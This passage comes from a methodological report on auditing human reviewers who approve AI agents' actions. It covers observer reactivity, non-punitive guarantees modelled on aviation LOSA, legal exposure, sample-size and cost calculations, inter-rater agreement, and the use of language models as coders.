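| Deletions and changes to live systems | 84 of 120 (70%) | 244 of 400 (61%) |
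| Everything else | 40 of 80 (50%) | 576 of 1,600 (36%) |
| All requests | 124 of 200 (62%) | 820 of 2,000 (41%) |

Risky requests made up 60% of the observed approvals but only 20% of the others, and reviewers open the details of risky requests more often anyway. If the observed sessions had contained the ordinary mix, the observed rate would have been

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 50% = 54%

So 8 of the 21 points come from the mix of requests. The other 13 are the estimate of reactivity, assuming the observed days weren't unusual in some other way.

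If the company only wants to know how often reviewers open the details, it can read the 41% from the log. It needs the correction for things that only an observer can see. If the observers found, after the same adjustment for the mix, that reviewers consulted a colleague or another source outside the log in 40% of approvals, multiplying that figure by 41/54 would give about 30%.

That calculation assumes that being watched affects both acts equally, which may be wrong. In the study by Rahe and colleagues, staff cleaned their hands more often but used about the same amount of disinfectant. If being watched doesn't affect how often reviewers consult outside sources, the true figure is still 40%. If it affects how often they consult outside sources more than how often they open the details, the true figure is below 30%.

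The comparison also can't correct for what a reviewer is thinking. A reviewer may open the details only because the observer is there, and not read them. The observer would count this as an extra check, and it would appear as one in the log.

Reviewers can also affect which sessions are observed. A reviewer with a difficult migration to approve may wait until the observer has left, and no adjustment can recover the missing session. Others may refuse observation entirely. If their combined log entries show that they open the details less often than everyone else, the observers' results describe only the more careful part of the team.

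Finally, "unobserved" only means that no person is watching. Reviewers know that the log is running, and telling them about the comparison reminds them of it. If that makes them more careful when alone, the gap will shrink and the company will underestimate how much the observer changed their behaviour.

### What LOSA promises

Reviewers will know they are being observed, but their employer can reduce what they stand to lose. LOSA's developers worried from the start that pilots who saw an audit as a threat to their jobs might "fake good performance", as Klinect and colleagues put it. They argued that unless the airline earns pilots' trust, the audit becomes just an elaborate version of the ordinary flight check.

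Their remedy is a non-punitive guarantee, a promise that nobody will use the observations to discipline or rank the people observed. The observation form is anonymous and omits even flight numbers and dates. The airline sees results only for a whole fleet or the whole company, and only the observer and the analysts know who made each observation. The forms go to someone management and the union jointly appoint, or to a neutral outside body.

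Klinect and colleagues report that few crews use their right to refuse an observation. They treat many refusals as a sign that pilots don't trust the project, and say the airline should then suspend it immediately. They also suggest checking before the first flight by asking pilots at random in the crew room what the audit is for.

The FAA has similar terms for observing maintenance and loading staff, and says management shouldn't start a project that labour doesn't endorse. If pilots have no union to sign the agreement, Klinect and colleagues advise the airline to seek support from a group that represents them. Most software teams would probably have to do the same.

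Leaving names off the form would protect a reviewer less than it protects a pilot. Anyone with the approval log could identify the reviewer from a note that someone approved a 41-line migration 95 seconds after the request appeared. So the form would also have to leave out exact times, system names and probably the length of the script, which are some of the details that make a narrative useful.

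Measuring how much being watched changes reviewers' behavior makes it harder to keep them anonymous, because someone has to match each observed session to the same reviewer's ordinary log. An outside body could do the matching, give the company only the totals and then destroy the key that links sessions to people.

### The law behind the promise

Aviation safety programmes also have some legal protection. A federal statute stops the FAA from publicly releasing LOSA reports that airlines submitted voluntarily. In its rules, ICAO asks countries to limit the use of safety data in disciplinary and court proceedings, except in cases such as gross negligence and wilful misconduct. European Union law forbids employers from punishing staff on the basis of aviation incident reports, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

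American hospitals have stronger protection in court. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its safety analyses to a listed patient safety organisation. Lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses for a lawsuit, though there is a narrow exception for criminal cases. The act doesn't protect the patient's original medical record, so people can still find out what happened to the patient.

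Most companies that observe people approving agents' actions would not be covered by a comparable law. A hospital that uses agents might be able to bring its observations under the 2005 act. A software company would have to rely on a contract with its staff, which doesn't bind courts or regulators.

### Where the promise would come under strain

Combined figures can identify people even without names. Suppose the company reports that a team of four reviewers made a visible check in 60 of 100 approvals, including 55 of the 75 on the billing system. If only three of them work on billing, anyone can subtract to find that the fourth made a visible check in only 5 of 25 approvals. The safest report for such a team gives no rates and lists only faults in the process, such as a test result that is hard to find. If the company needs the numbers, promising anonymity would be dishonest, so it should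 tell the reviewers that their manager may be able to recognise them and has agreed not to act on it.

An observer hears a reviewer say, "That's the live customer table, but someone will have a backup," and sees him approve the deletion before she can stop him. Nobody has a backup. The guarantee of no punishment should cover the observer's form but not the event itself, since the company can still investigate using the approval log and the agent's saved conversation, which it would have had anyway. But the form may hold the only evidence that he knew the table was live. An agreement could allow the company to use the form in cases of deliberate or reckless harm, if a panel that includes a reviewers' representative agrees. This exception has to be in the agreement before the first visit, because if management adds it after an accident, reviewers will assume it can add others.

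A court can order an employer to hand over the observers' notes, for example if a customer who lost data sues, and the employer's promise to reviewers doesn't give it a right to refuse. Even aviation's protections have limits. After a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court declined to create a special privilege for the safety reports that the airline's pilots had submitted voluntarily. A company can reduce the risk by keeping few records and deleting the original notes on a fixed schedule. But it generally can't delete relevant notes once it expects a lawsuit, so it has to set the schedule early and follow it.

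A company shouldn't tell reviewers that nobody outside the programme will ever see the notes, because a regulator could demand them. Data protection authorities in Europe can order a company to hand over information they need for an investigation, and financial regulators have similar powers over banks. The company can offer the regulator combined results first and ask it to keep the rest confidential. It can also promise to tell reviewers about a request when the law allows.

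**A manager who wants rankings** is probably the most likely of the five. She may mean well, and might say that she doesn't want to punish anyone and only needs to know whom to send on a course. But reviewers would soon learn what a low rank meant, and the ranking would often be wrong. If two reviewers each check half of their approvals and an observer sees 20 from each, luck alone will make their scores differ by at least 15 percentage points about 43% of the time. If an outside body holds the data, the manager can't produce a ranking, so nobody has to rely on her restraint.

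### Approvals that someone must answer for

Some people object to the guarantee of no punishment because, they argue, a person approves an agent's action so that somebody is responsible for it. A doctor who signs a prescription drafted by an agent has a professional duty to check it. Under American law, the chief executive of a listed company certifies its accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An employer can't waive duties like these. A patient who received the wrong drug might also reasonably ask why the hospital had watched doctors approve prescriptions without reading them and promised not to do anything about it.

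The EU's AI Act puts a duty on the employer as well. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If observers find that its reviewers don't read anything, the company would be unwise to do nothing about it. Some companies' lawyers may prefer not to observe reviewers, because a known problem is harder to excuse. That is a poor reason to avoid finding out, but it may well stop some programmes from starting.

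The usual answer to the objection, often called "just culture", is to treat error and recklessness differently. People who make honest mistakes get help, while people who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk can face discipline. Many versions add a middle category for people who have drifted into unsafe habits without appreciating the danger. These people get coaching, and the organisation looks at why the habit was easier than following the rule.

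Most rubber-stamping probably belongs in the middle category. A reviewer who skims because he has 40 minutes for 120 requests isn't reckless. A common test is whether a similar colleague would have done the same in his position. The answer will often be yes, since 64% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved at least one type of action without close review. That suggests a fault in the system, though the habit can still be dangerous even if it is common.

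The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what the reviewer knew. The man who said aloud that the table was live had understood the risk. If he had said nothing, an observer couldn't have told whether he was reckless or had misread the name. A company that disciplines reviewers for recklessness should therefore require more evidence than a quick click that they understood the danger.

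It can also separate learning from accountability. Observers could study how reviewers ordinarily work, under the promise of no punishment, while other people investigate accidents and check that staff meet their legal duties. A doctor would still answer to the licensing body for a prescription, but the observer's notes wouldn't be the routine way to find her mistakes.

### Whether the promise makes people act normally

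There is little evidence that promising reviewers no punishment makes them act normally when watched. No published study appears to have compared people who were given this promise with similar people who weren't, and measured how much each group's behavior changed under observation.

Klinect and colleagues wrote in 2003 that, as far as the LOSA Collaborative knew, no airline had disciplined a pilot over anything seen in more than 2,200 audited flights. That suggests airlines kept their promise not to punish pilots, but it doesn't show how the pilots behaved. Better evidence is that crews made errors and even broke rules on purpose in front of observers, so they can't have been hiding everything. They may still have broken fewer rules than usual, and flight recorders can measure only some of the difference.

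The FAA says, without giving data, that frontline employees may change their behaviour at the start of a programme but soon return to normal when the observers are their peers. Purssell and colleagues looked for hand-hygiene studies in which staff had time to get used to an observer, and found none. Hospital staff are used to auditors, but they still clean their hands more when one is in sight.

People may behave differently depending on who observes them. In the German intensive care unit, the student recorded 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% over the years. Staff may have made more effort for someone with authority, which would support using peers as observers. But the two didn't watch the same shifts, so the comparison is weak.

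The same study gives reason to doubt that a guarantee could remove reactivity. The researchers collected no data that could identify staff, and the student presumably had no power to punish anyone, yet staff cleaned their hands more. People also want to look competent to others, and a promise not to discipline them doesn't change that. A reviewer who isn't worried about his job may still not want a colleague to see him approve a script he hasn't read.

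A company with enough teams could test the guarantee using its logs. It would start with an ordinary notice about the observations, then introduce the signed guarantee to different teams on random dates. It also could not punish anyone over observations made before the guarantee. Reviewers might open the details 13 points more often when watched than when alone before the guarantee, and only 5 points more often after it. That would be good evidence that the guarantee worked if the gap narrowed because reviewers opened the details less often when watched. If it narrowed because they opened them more often when alone, the programme would have improved their work without showing that they felt freer to act normally in front of an observer.

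## How many sessions must be watched, and at what cost

To tell a 13-point gap from a 5-point one, a company has to measure reviewers' checking fairly precisely, and that takes a lot of observation. Suppose it wants to know how often reviewers open the full command before approving. The number of approvals it needs is

*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the rate it expects and *e* is the margin of error it will accept. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96, which means that if the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of its estimates would fall within the margin. A rate of 50% needs the largest sample. With a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or 385 approvals after rounding up.

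The formula assumes that the approvals are independent, but approvals in one session resemble each other because the same person makes them in the same mood and under the same deadline. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the resemblance. At 0, two approvals from one session are no more alike than two from different sessions. At 1, a reviewer who checks one request in a session checks them all. With *m* approvals per session, the company has to multiply its sample by

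1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If *m* is 20 and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8. The company then needs about 1,850 approvals, or 93 sessions. The 0.2 is an assumption, which a team could replace with its own estimate after about a dozen sessions.

Staying longer with each reviewer saves few visits:

| Approvals rated per session | Sessions needed | Approvals rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 139 | 695 |
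| 20 | 93 | 1,860 |
| 50 | 84 | 4,200 |

The company needs at least 77 sessions (385 × 0.2), however long they are. If it has only ten reviewers, it would have to visit each about nine times, and the result would be weak evidence about the people it hires next.

### Observer hours

Suppose a reviewer answers 20 requests in two hours. The observer watches for two hours, spends two minutes on a form for each request, and takes another 20 minutes to arrange the visit and write the narrative. That is three hours per session, or 279 hours for 93 sessions. A second observer joins 19 of the sessions so the company can compare the two observers' ratings, which adds 57 hours. Klinect and colleagues cap LOSA observers at 15 flights each to prevent fatigue. With the same cap, the company needs eight observers, and training each one for three days adds 192 hours. Four people then spend a day reviewing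 the forms.

The total is about 560 hours, or 14 weeks of one person's full-time work. At $100 an hour, that's $56,000.

If an observer stays for only half an hour and rates five approvals, each visit takes about an hour of her time, so 139 visits take 139 hours instead of 279. But reviewers then have less time to get used to her, and she is more likely to miss checks they made before she arrived.

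Airlines accept much smaller samples. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guide for airlines, recommends at least 50 observations for each fleet. For a rate near 50%, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if every flight is independent. That's enough to find a procedure that half the crews ignore, but not to measure a modest improvement.

The guide's example has this problem. An airline finds unstable approaches on 16% of flights, makes changes, finds them on 12% three years later and concludes that the changes worked. If each audit covered 300 flights, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The airline would need nearly 1,200 flights in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting such a fall. Two audits of 93 sessions each would probably detect a rise in checking from 50% to 60%, but would usually miss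 a rise to 55%.

### Dangerous requests are too rare

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, 93 sessions will contain about two dangerous requests on average, with a 16% chance of containing none. If there are two and the reviewers refuse both, the result rules out very little, because reviewers who catch only 22% of dangerous requests would refuse both about one time in 20.

To estimate the refusal rate for dangerous requests to within 5 percentage points, the company would need to observe about 385 dangerous requests. At one per 1,000 requests, it would have to watch 385,000 requests. With 20 requests per three-hour session, that would take nearly 58,000 hours. An affordable amount of observation can therefore measure how often reviewers check requests, but not how often they catch dangerous ones.

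Choosing requests by risk helps somewhat. Suppose a company's log holds 10,000 requests, of which 500 are deletions or changes to live systems and 9,500 are routine. Ten requests are dangerous, eight of them among the 500. A random sample of 400 would probably contain no dangerous requests, while a sample of 200 from each group would contain about three.

The company must then weight the results, because it has deliberately rated too many risky requests:

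| Group | In the log | Rated | Checked | Each rated request stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 2.5 requests |
| Routine | 9,500 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 47.5 requests |

Adding the two groups gives 220 checks in 400 requests, or 55%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all requests, which gives (140 × 2.5 + 80 × 47.5) / 10,000, or 41.5%. Its margin of error is about 6.5 points, compared with 4.8 for a random 400, before accounting for the similarity of requests within a session. The company accepts a less precise overall estimate to learn more about the risky requests. It still has to rate some routine requests, because whoever sorted them may have put a dangerous one in the wrong group.

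This kind of sampling suits recordings. A live observer can use it only when she knows about risky work in advance, such as a scheduled migration.

### Whether two observers agree

More sessions won't help if the observers' ratings are unreliable. Suppose two observers rate the same 100 approvals:

| | Observer B: checked | Observer B: unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer A: checked | 60 | 10 | 70 |
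| Observer A: unchecked | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80%, but some of that is luck. Two people who each called 70% of approvals "checked" at random would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

So the observers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Both would report a checking rate of 70%, because their disagreements cancel out. A company might accept this level of agreement if it wants only the overall rate, though both observers could be wrong. The agreement is too low to show whether reviewers are right more often about the requests they check, because the observers disagree on a fifth of the ratings.

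Kappa also depends on how common checking is. Suppose the observers had agreed that 79 approvals were checked and one was unchecked, and had disagreed on the other 20, with each observer marking 10 of them as checked. They would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. A company should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa.

A few slips can change kappa a lot in a small sample. For *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator judged whether 60 episodes of an AI agent's work called for someone to step in. For three episodes, the annotator meant yes but pressed the key for no. Kappa against the automated judge was 0.791 with those slips and 0.921 after the researchers corrected them. They reported both figures, which is good practice because people are more likely to look for slips when agreement is disappointing.

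### Training and careless observers

Coders need practice to reach good agreement. For *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), two researchers developed codes for recordings of programmers, then each coded the same 60 minutes of material and compared the results. They repeated this with new samples until kappa passed 0.85, which took three rounds. They therefore double-coded three of the roughly 21 hours of sessions to establish agreement. For *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), three researchers coded the same 20% of the videos, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.828 and divided up the rest. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody checks whether the coders still agree later. Spreading the double-coded sessions over the whole study would be safer.

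Some categories are hard to label even after training. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two research assistants labelled 80 sessions of educational dialogue after long discussions of difficult cases. They found it particularly hard to tell a confused student from a frustrated one who just wanted the answer. Observers of approvals face a similar difficulty when a reviewer asks the agent a question, because the reviewer may want information or only reassurance.

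Observers can also fill in forms without watching, which safety managers call "pencil whipping". Quotas encourage this, because an observer with two more forms due by Friday can tick "checked" down the page in a minute. If reviewers actually check 90% of their approvals, an observer who always ticks "checked" will still agree with a careful colleague 90% of the time. Kappa is worth calculating because it would be zero in this case.

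Under the FAA's guide, a trainer reviews each observer's first one or two flights, discards any that the observer can't describe properly, and can drop observers who don't meet the standard. The guide suggests training more people than the airline needs. An analyst also compares the codes on every form with the observer's narrative. For approvals, the narrative should include something that isn't in the log, such as what the reviewer looked at while the agent was working. A company that uses recordings can test its observers by slipping in a few clips whose correct ratings it already knows.

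### What organisations spend

Few costs are published. The LOSA Collaborative's *Our LOSA and TEM Service Packages* lists continuous audits by annual subscription from $12,000. The basic package includes setup help, observer training and data collection software. Larger packages add data checking and analysis, but the page gives no separate prices for them. The airline still has to supply the observers.

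Observers' time is probably the larger cost. According to the FAA, an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least ten observers, who each train for two or three days and then observe no more than two flights a day. If ten observers train for three days each and observe one or two flights a day, they will spend 105 to 180 working days between them, excluding analysis. The FAA says the whole process takes 6 to 12 months. It also says that observers of maintenance and loading crews work within their normal shifts and, depending on staffing, might make anything from one observation a shift to two or three a week.

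Cleaning one's hands takes seconds and is a much simpler act than approving an AI agent's action. *Hand-hygiene compliance by hospital staff and incidence of health-care-associated infections, Finland* describes a hospital where nurses observed whether their colleagues did it, aiming for at least ten observations per ward each month. Observing and reporting took four to six working hours per ward every three weeks. If the nurses made only ten observations a month, each took 35 to 52 minutes, including reporting. They probably made more, which would lower the figure.

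Automatic counting covers far more events than human observation. In the Brazilian intensive care unit, human observers recorded about 1,500 occasions for cleaning hands over two phases of the study, while the electronic system recorded 26,421 with no observer present. Schaffzin (2022), in *Electronic hand hygiene monitoring systems are the wave of the future*, notes that these systems need sensors and an analyst, but after installation a unit pays only for maintenance if its layout stays the same. An approval log needs no sensors, but software interfaces change often, and someone may need to check after each new version of the approval prompt that the log still records the right clicks.

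Video doesn't necessarily save watching time. *Video Surveillance of Hand Hygiene* compared live observers with video reviewers at a hospital in Jaipur. Each method covered 30 minutes at a time in the same areas, so the video took as long to watch. In the first month, the live observers reported 67% compliance and the video reviewers 20%, although staff knew about the cameras. Differences in what each method could see may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably reactivity, meaning that staff changed their behavior because an observer was present. A company that spent its whole budget on live sessions could get an estimate with a 5-point margin of error that is still 40 points too high.

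### Language models as coders

A language model can read thousands of transcripts without fatigue, so it could replace some human coders. Studies from 2026 suggest that models are good at labelling actions but much worse at labelling thought.

Agreement between model and human labels differed widely in two studies. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model labelled what coding agents did at each step and where failed tasks went wrong. Three people labelled the same material, and their average kappa with the model was 0.929 over 15,610 labels. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and one person marked the steps in which an agent was reasoning, planning or doing something similar. Kappa was only 0.14 for reasoning and 0.22 for planning. The model found reasoning in 18 of the 56 steps, and the person found it in eight.

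That sample was small, but *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) tested three stronger models and also found high agreement on broad actions and lower agreement on finer distinctions. All of these labels described agents' behaviour. Labelling a person's thinking is presumably harder, since an agent often writes its reasoning down.

Models can consistently code what people write. Three models used 37 codes to sort 380 prompts from the developers Qiao and colleagues recorded, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.903. The researchers had revised the code definitions after studying the models' disagreements, then had new sessions of the models code the same prompts, so agreement on new prompts might be lower. High agreement also doesn't show that the coding is correct, because all three models can make the same mistake.

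At Alibaba, a model rated customer-service chats for empathy and for how much information the staff sought. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports kappas of 0.88 and 0.86 for agreement between the model and human raters on a sample of 500 chats. In some disagreements, a human expert could infer effort that the chat didn't record, but the model could not. An approval transcript likewise doesn't record a reviewer checking the backup in another window.

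Longer judgements about a person's behaviour are harder for both people and models. *Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings from two experienced tutors and a model, which scored ten students' sessions with an AI tutor on ten traits, using a five-point scale. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.447 between the two tutors, 0.225 between the model and one tutor, and 0.340 between the model and the other. The model's scores averaged more than half a point higher than either tutor's. The model was small, and there were only ten sessions. The researchers warn against using the traits to evaluate employees without more validation.

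A model would be most likely to mistake activity for scrutiny when the activity produces a lot of text. A reviewer who types "please double-check this carefully" and approves whatever comes back leaves a transcript full of words about checking, while one who silently compares the command with the list of branches leaves no record of the check. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed hidden defects had often run generic checks or misread evidence of the fault, and a model that counts checks would treat both as scrutiny. The model should be instructed to judge whether a check could have revealed the particular danger, and allowed to answer "cannot tell".

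Recordings are harder to code than text. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort eight hours of students' screen recordings, second by second, into eight states such as waiting and inspecting. The researchers treat the results as preliminary because they haven't finished comparing the model's labels with human ones. They dropped one label, for moments when a student discovered what the tool could do, because the model used it too often. They had also discarded six of the 15 relevant recordings because they didn't show the work as it happened, so a company should expect to record more than it can use.

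Adding people's own accounts can help. In *TutorTrace* (2026), learners labelled their own behaviour, experts labelled some of the same sessions, and an automatic classifier labelled them from a log of the programming software. Kappa between each pair of sources ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. But the log didn't always show whether a learner was fixing an error or ignoring it and writing something new.

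Using a model to label sessions also costs money. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, tested 9 to 11 models on each labelling task against 100 examples labelled by people. Deciding whether a user was objecting to the agent's work was expensive because the model received the whole session up to that point for every message. In a session of 40 equally long messages, the model would process 820 messages' worth of text instead of 40.

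### Why people must still code a sample

People need to code a random sample to measure the model's error. They should do it without seeing the model's labels, as a co-author did with 12 new conversations for *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026). The sample can also correct the model's total. Suppose a model labels 62% of a month's 2,000 approvals as checked. In a random 200 of them, people label 45% as checked and the model labels 61%. The model's rate is 16 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate for the month is about 46%.

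How much this saves depends on how often the model and the people agree. If they disagree on 52 of the 200, the corrected rate has a margin of about 6.7 points, barely better than the 6.9 points from the 200 human ratings alone. If they disagree on only ten, the margin falls to about 3 points, and people alone would have to rate about 1,000 approvals to match it. These margins ignore the resemblance between approvals in the same session. A company should compare a model with human raters on a small sample before paying for it to code everything, and repeat the comparison when the model or the approval prompt changes.

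### Cost per useful finding

This comparison of the three methods uses the assumptions above and a few more. An auditor takes eight minutes to watch and rate a recorded clip, and setting up the recorder, the redaction and the legal paperwork takes 120 hours. Four auditors need training, and a second auditor rates a fifth of the clips. Each planted test takes an hour to prepare, check and reveal, and the software that inserts the tests takes 80 hours to build. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, and reviewers miss half of the dangerous requests, whether real or planted.

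| Method | Staff hours | What the company can estimate | Hours per missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 live sessions of two hours | 560 | Checking, within 5 points | About 600 |
| 139 live sessions of half an hour | 390 | Checking, within 5 points | About 1,100 |
| 695 clips, five from each of 139 sessions | 360 | Checking, within 5 points | About 1,000 |
| 93 planted tests, one per session | 170 | Catching, within 10 points | About 4 |

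Planted tests are so much more efficient than watching sessions for finding what reviewers miss that no reasonable change to the assumptions would reverse the order. Choosing clips by risk narrows the gap. In the earlier example, an auditor could watch all 500 risky requests in about 67 hours and see eight dangerous ones, four of which the reviewers missed. That is about 17 hours per miss, not counting the set-up, and she would still have to recognise each danger herself.

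In the first year, recordings cost nearly as much as short live visits because of the set-up. They become cheaper if the company repeats the audit with the same equipment and auditors.

Live observation seems much better suited to discovering faults in the process. A fault that affects one session in five, such as a test result that reviewers can't find, has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in the first ten sessions. With two trained observers, those ten sessions would take about 80 hours. A fault that affects one session in 20 would need 45 sessions for a 90% chance of appearing, and an observer might still not recognise it.
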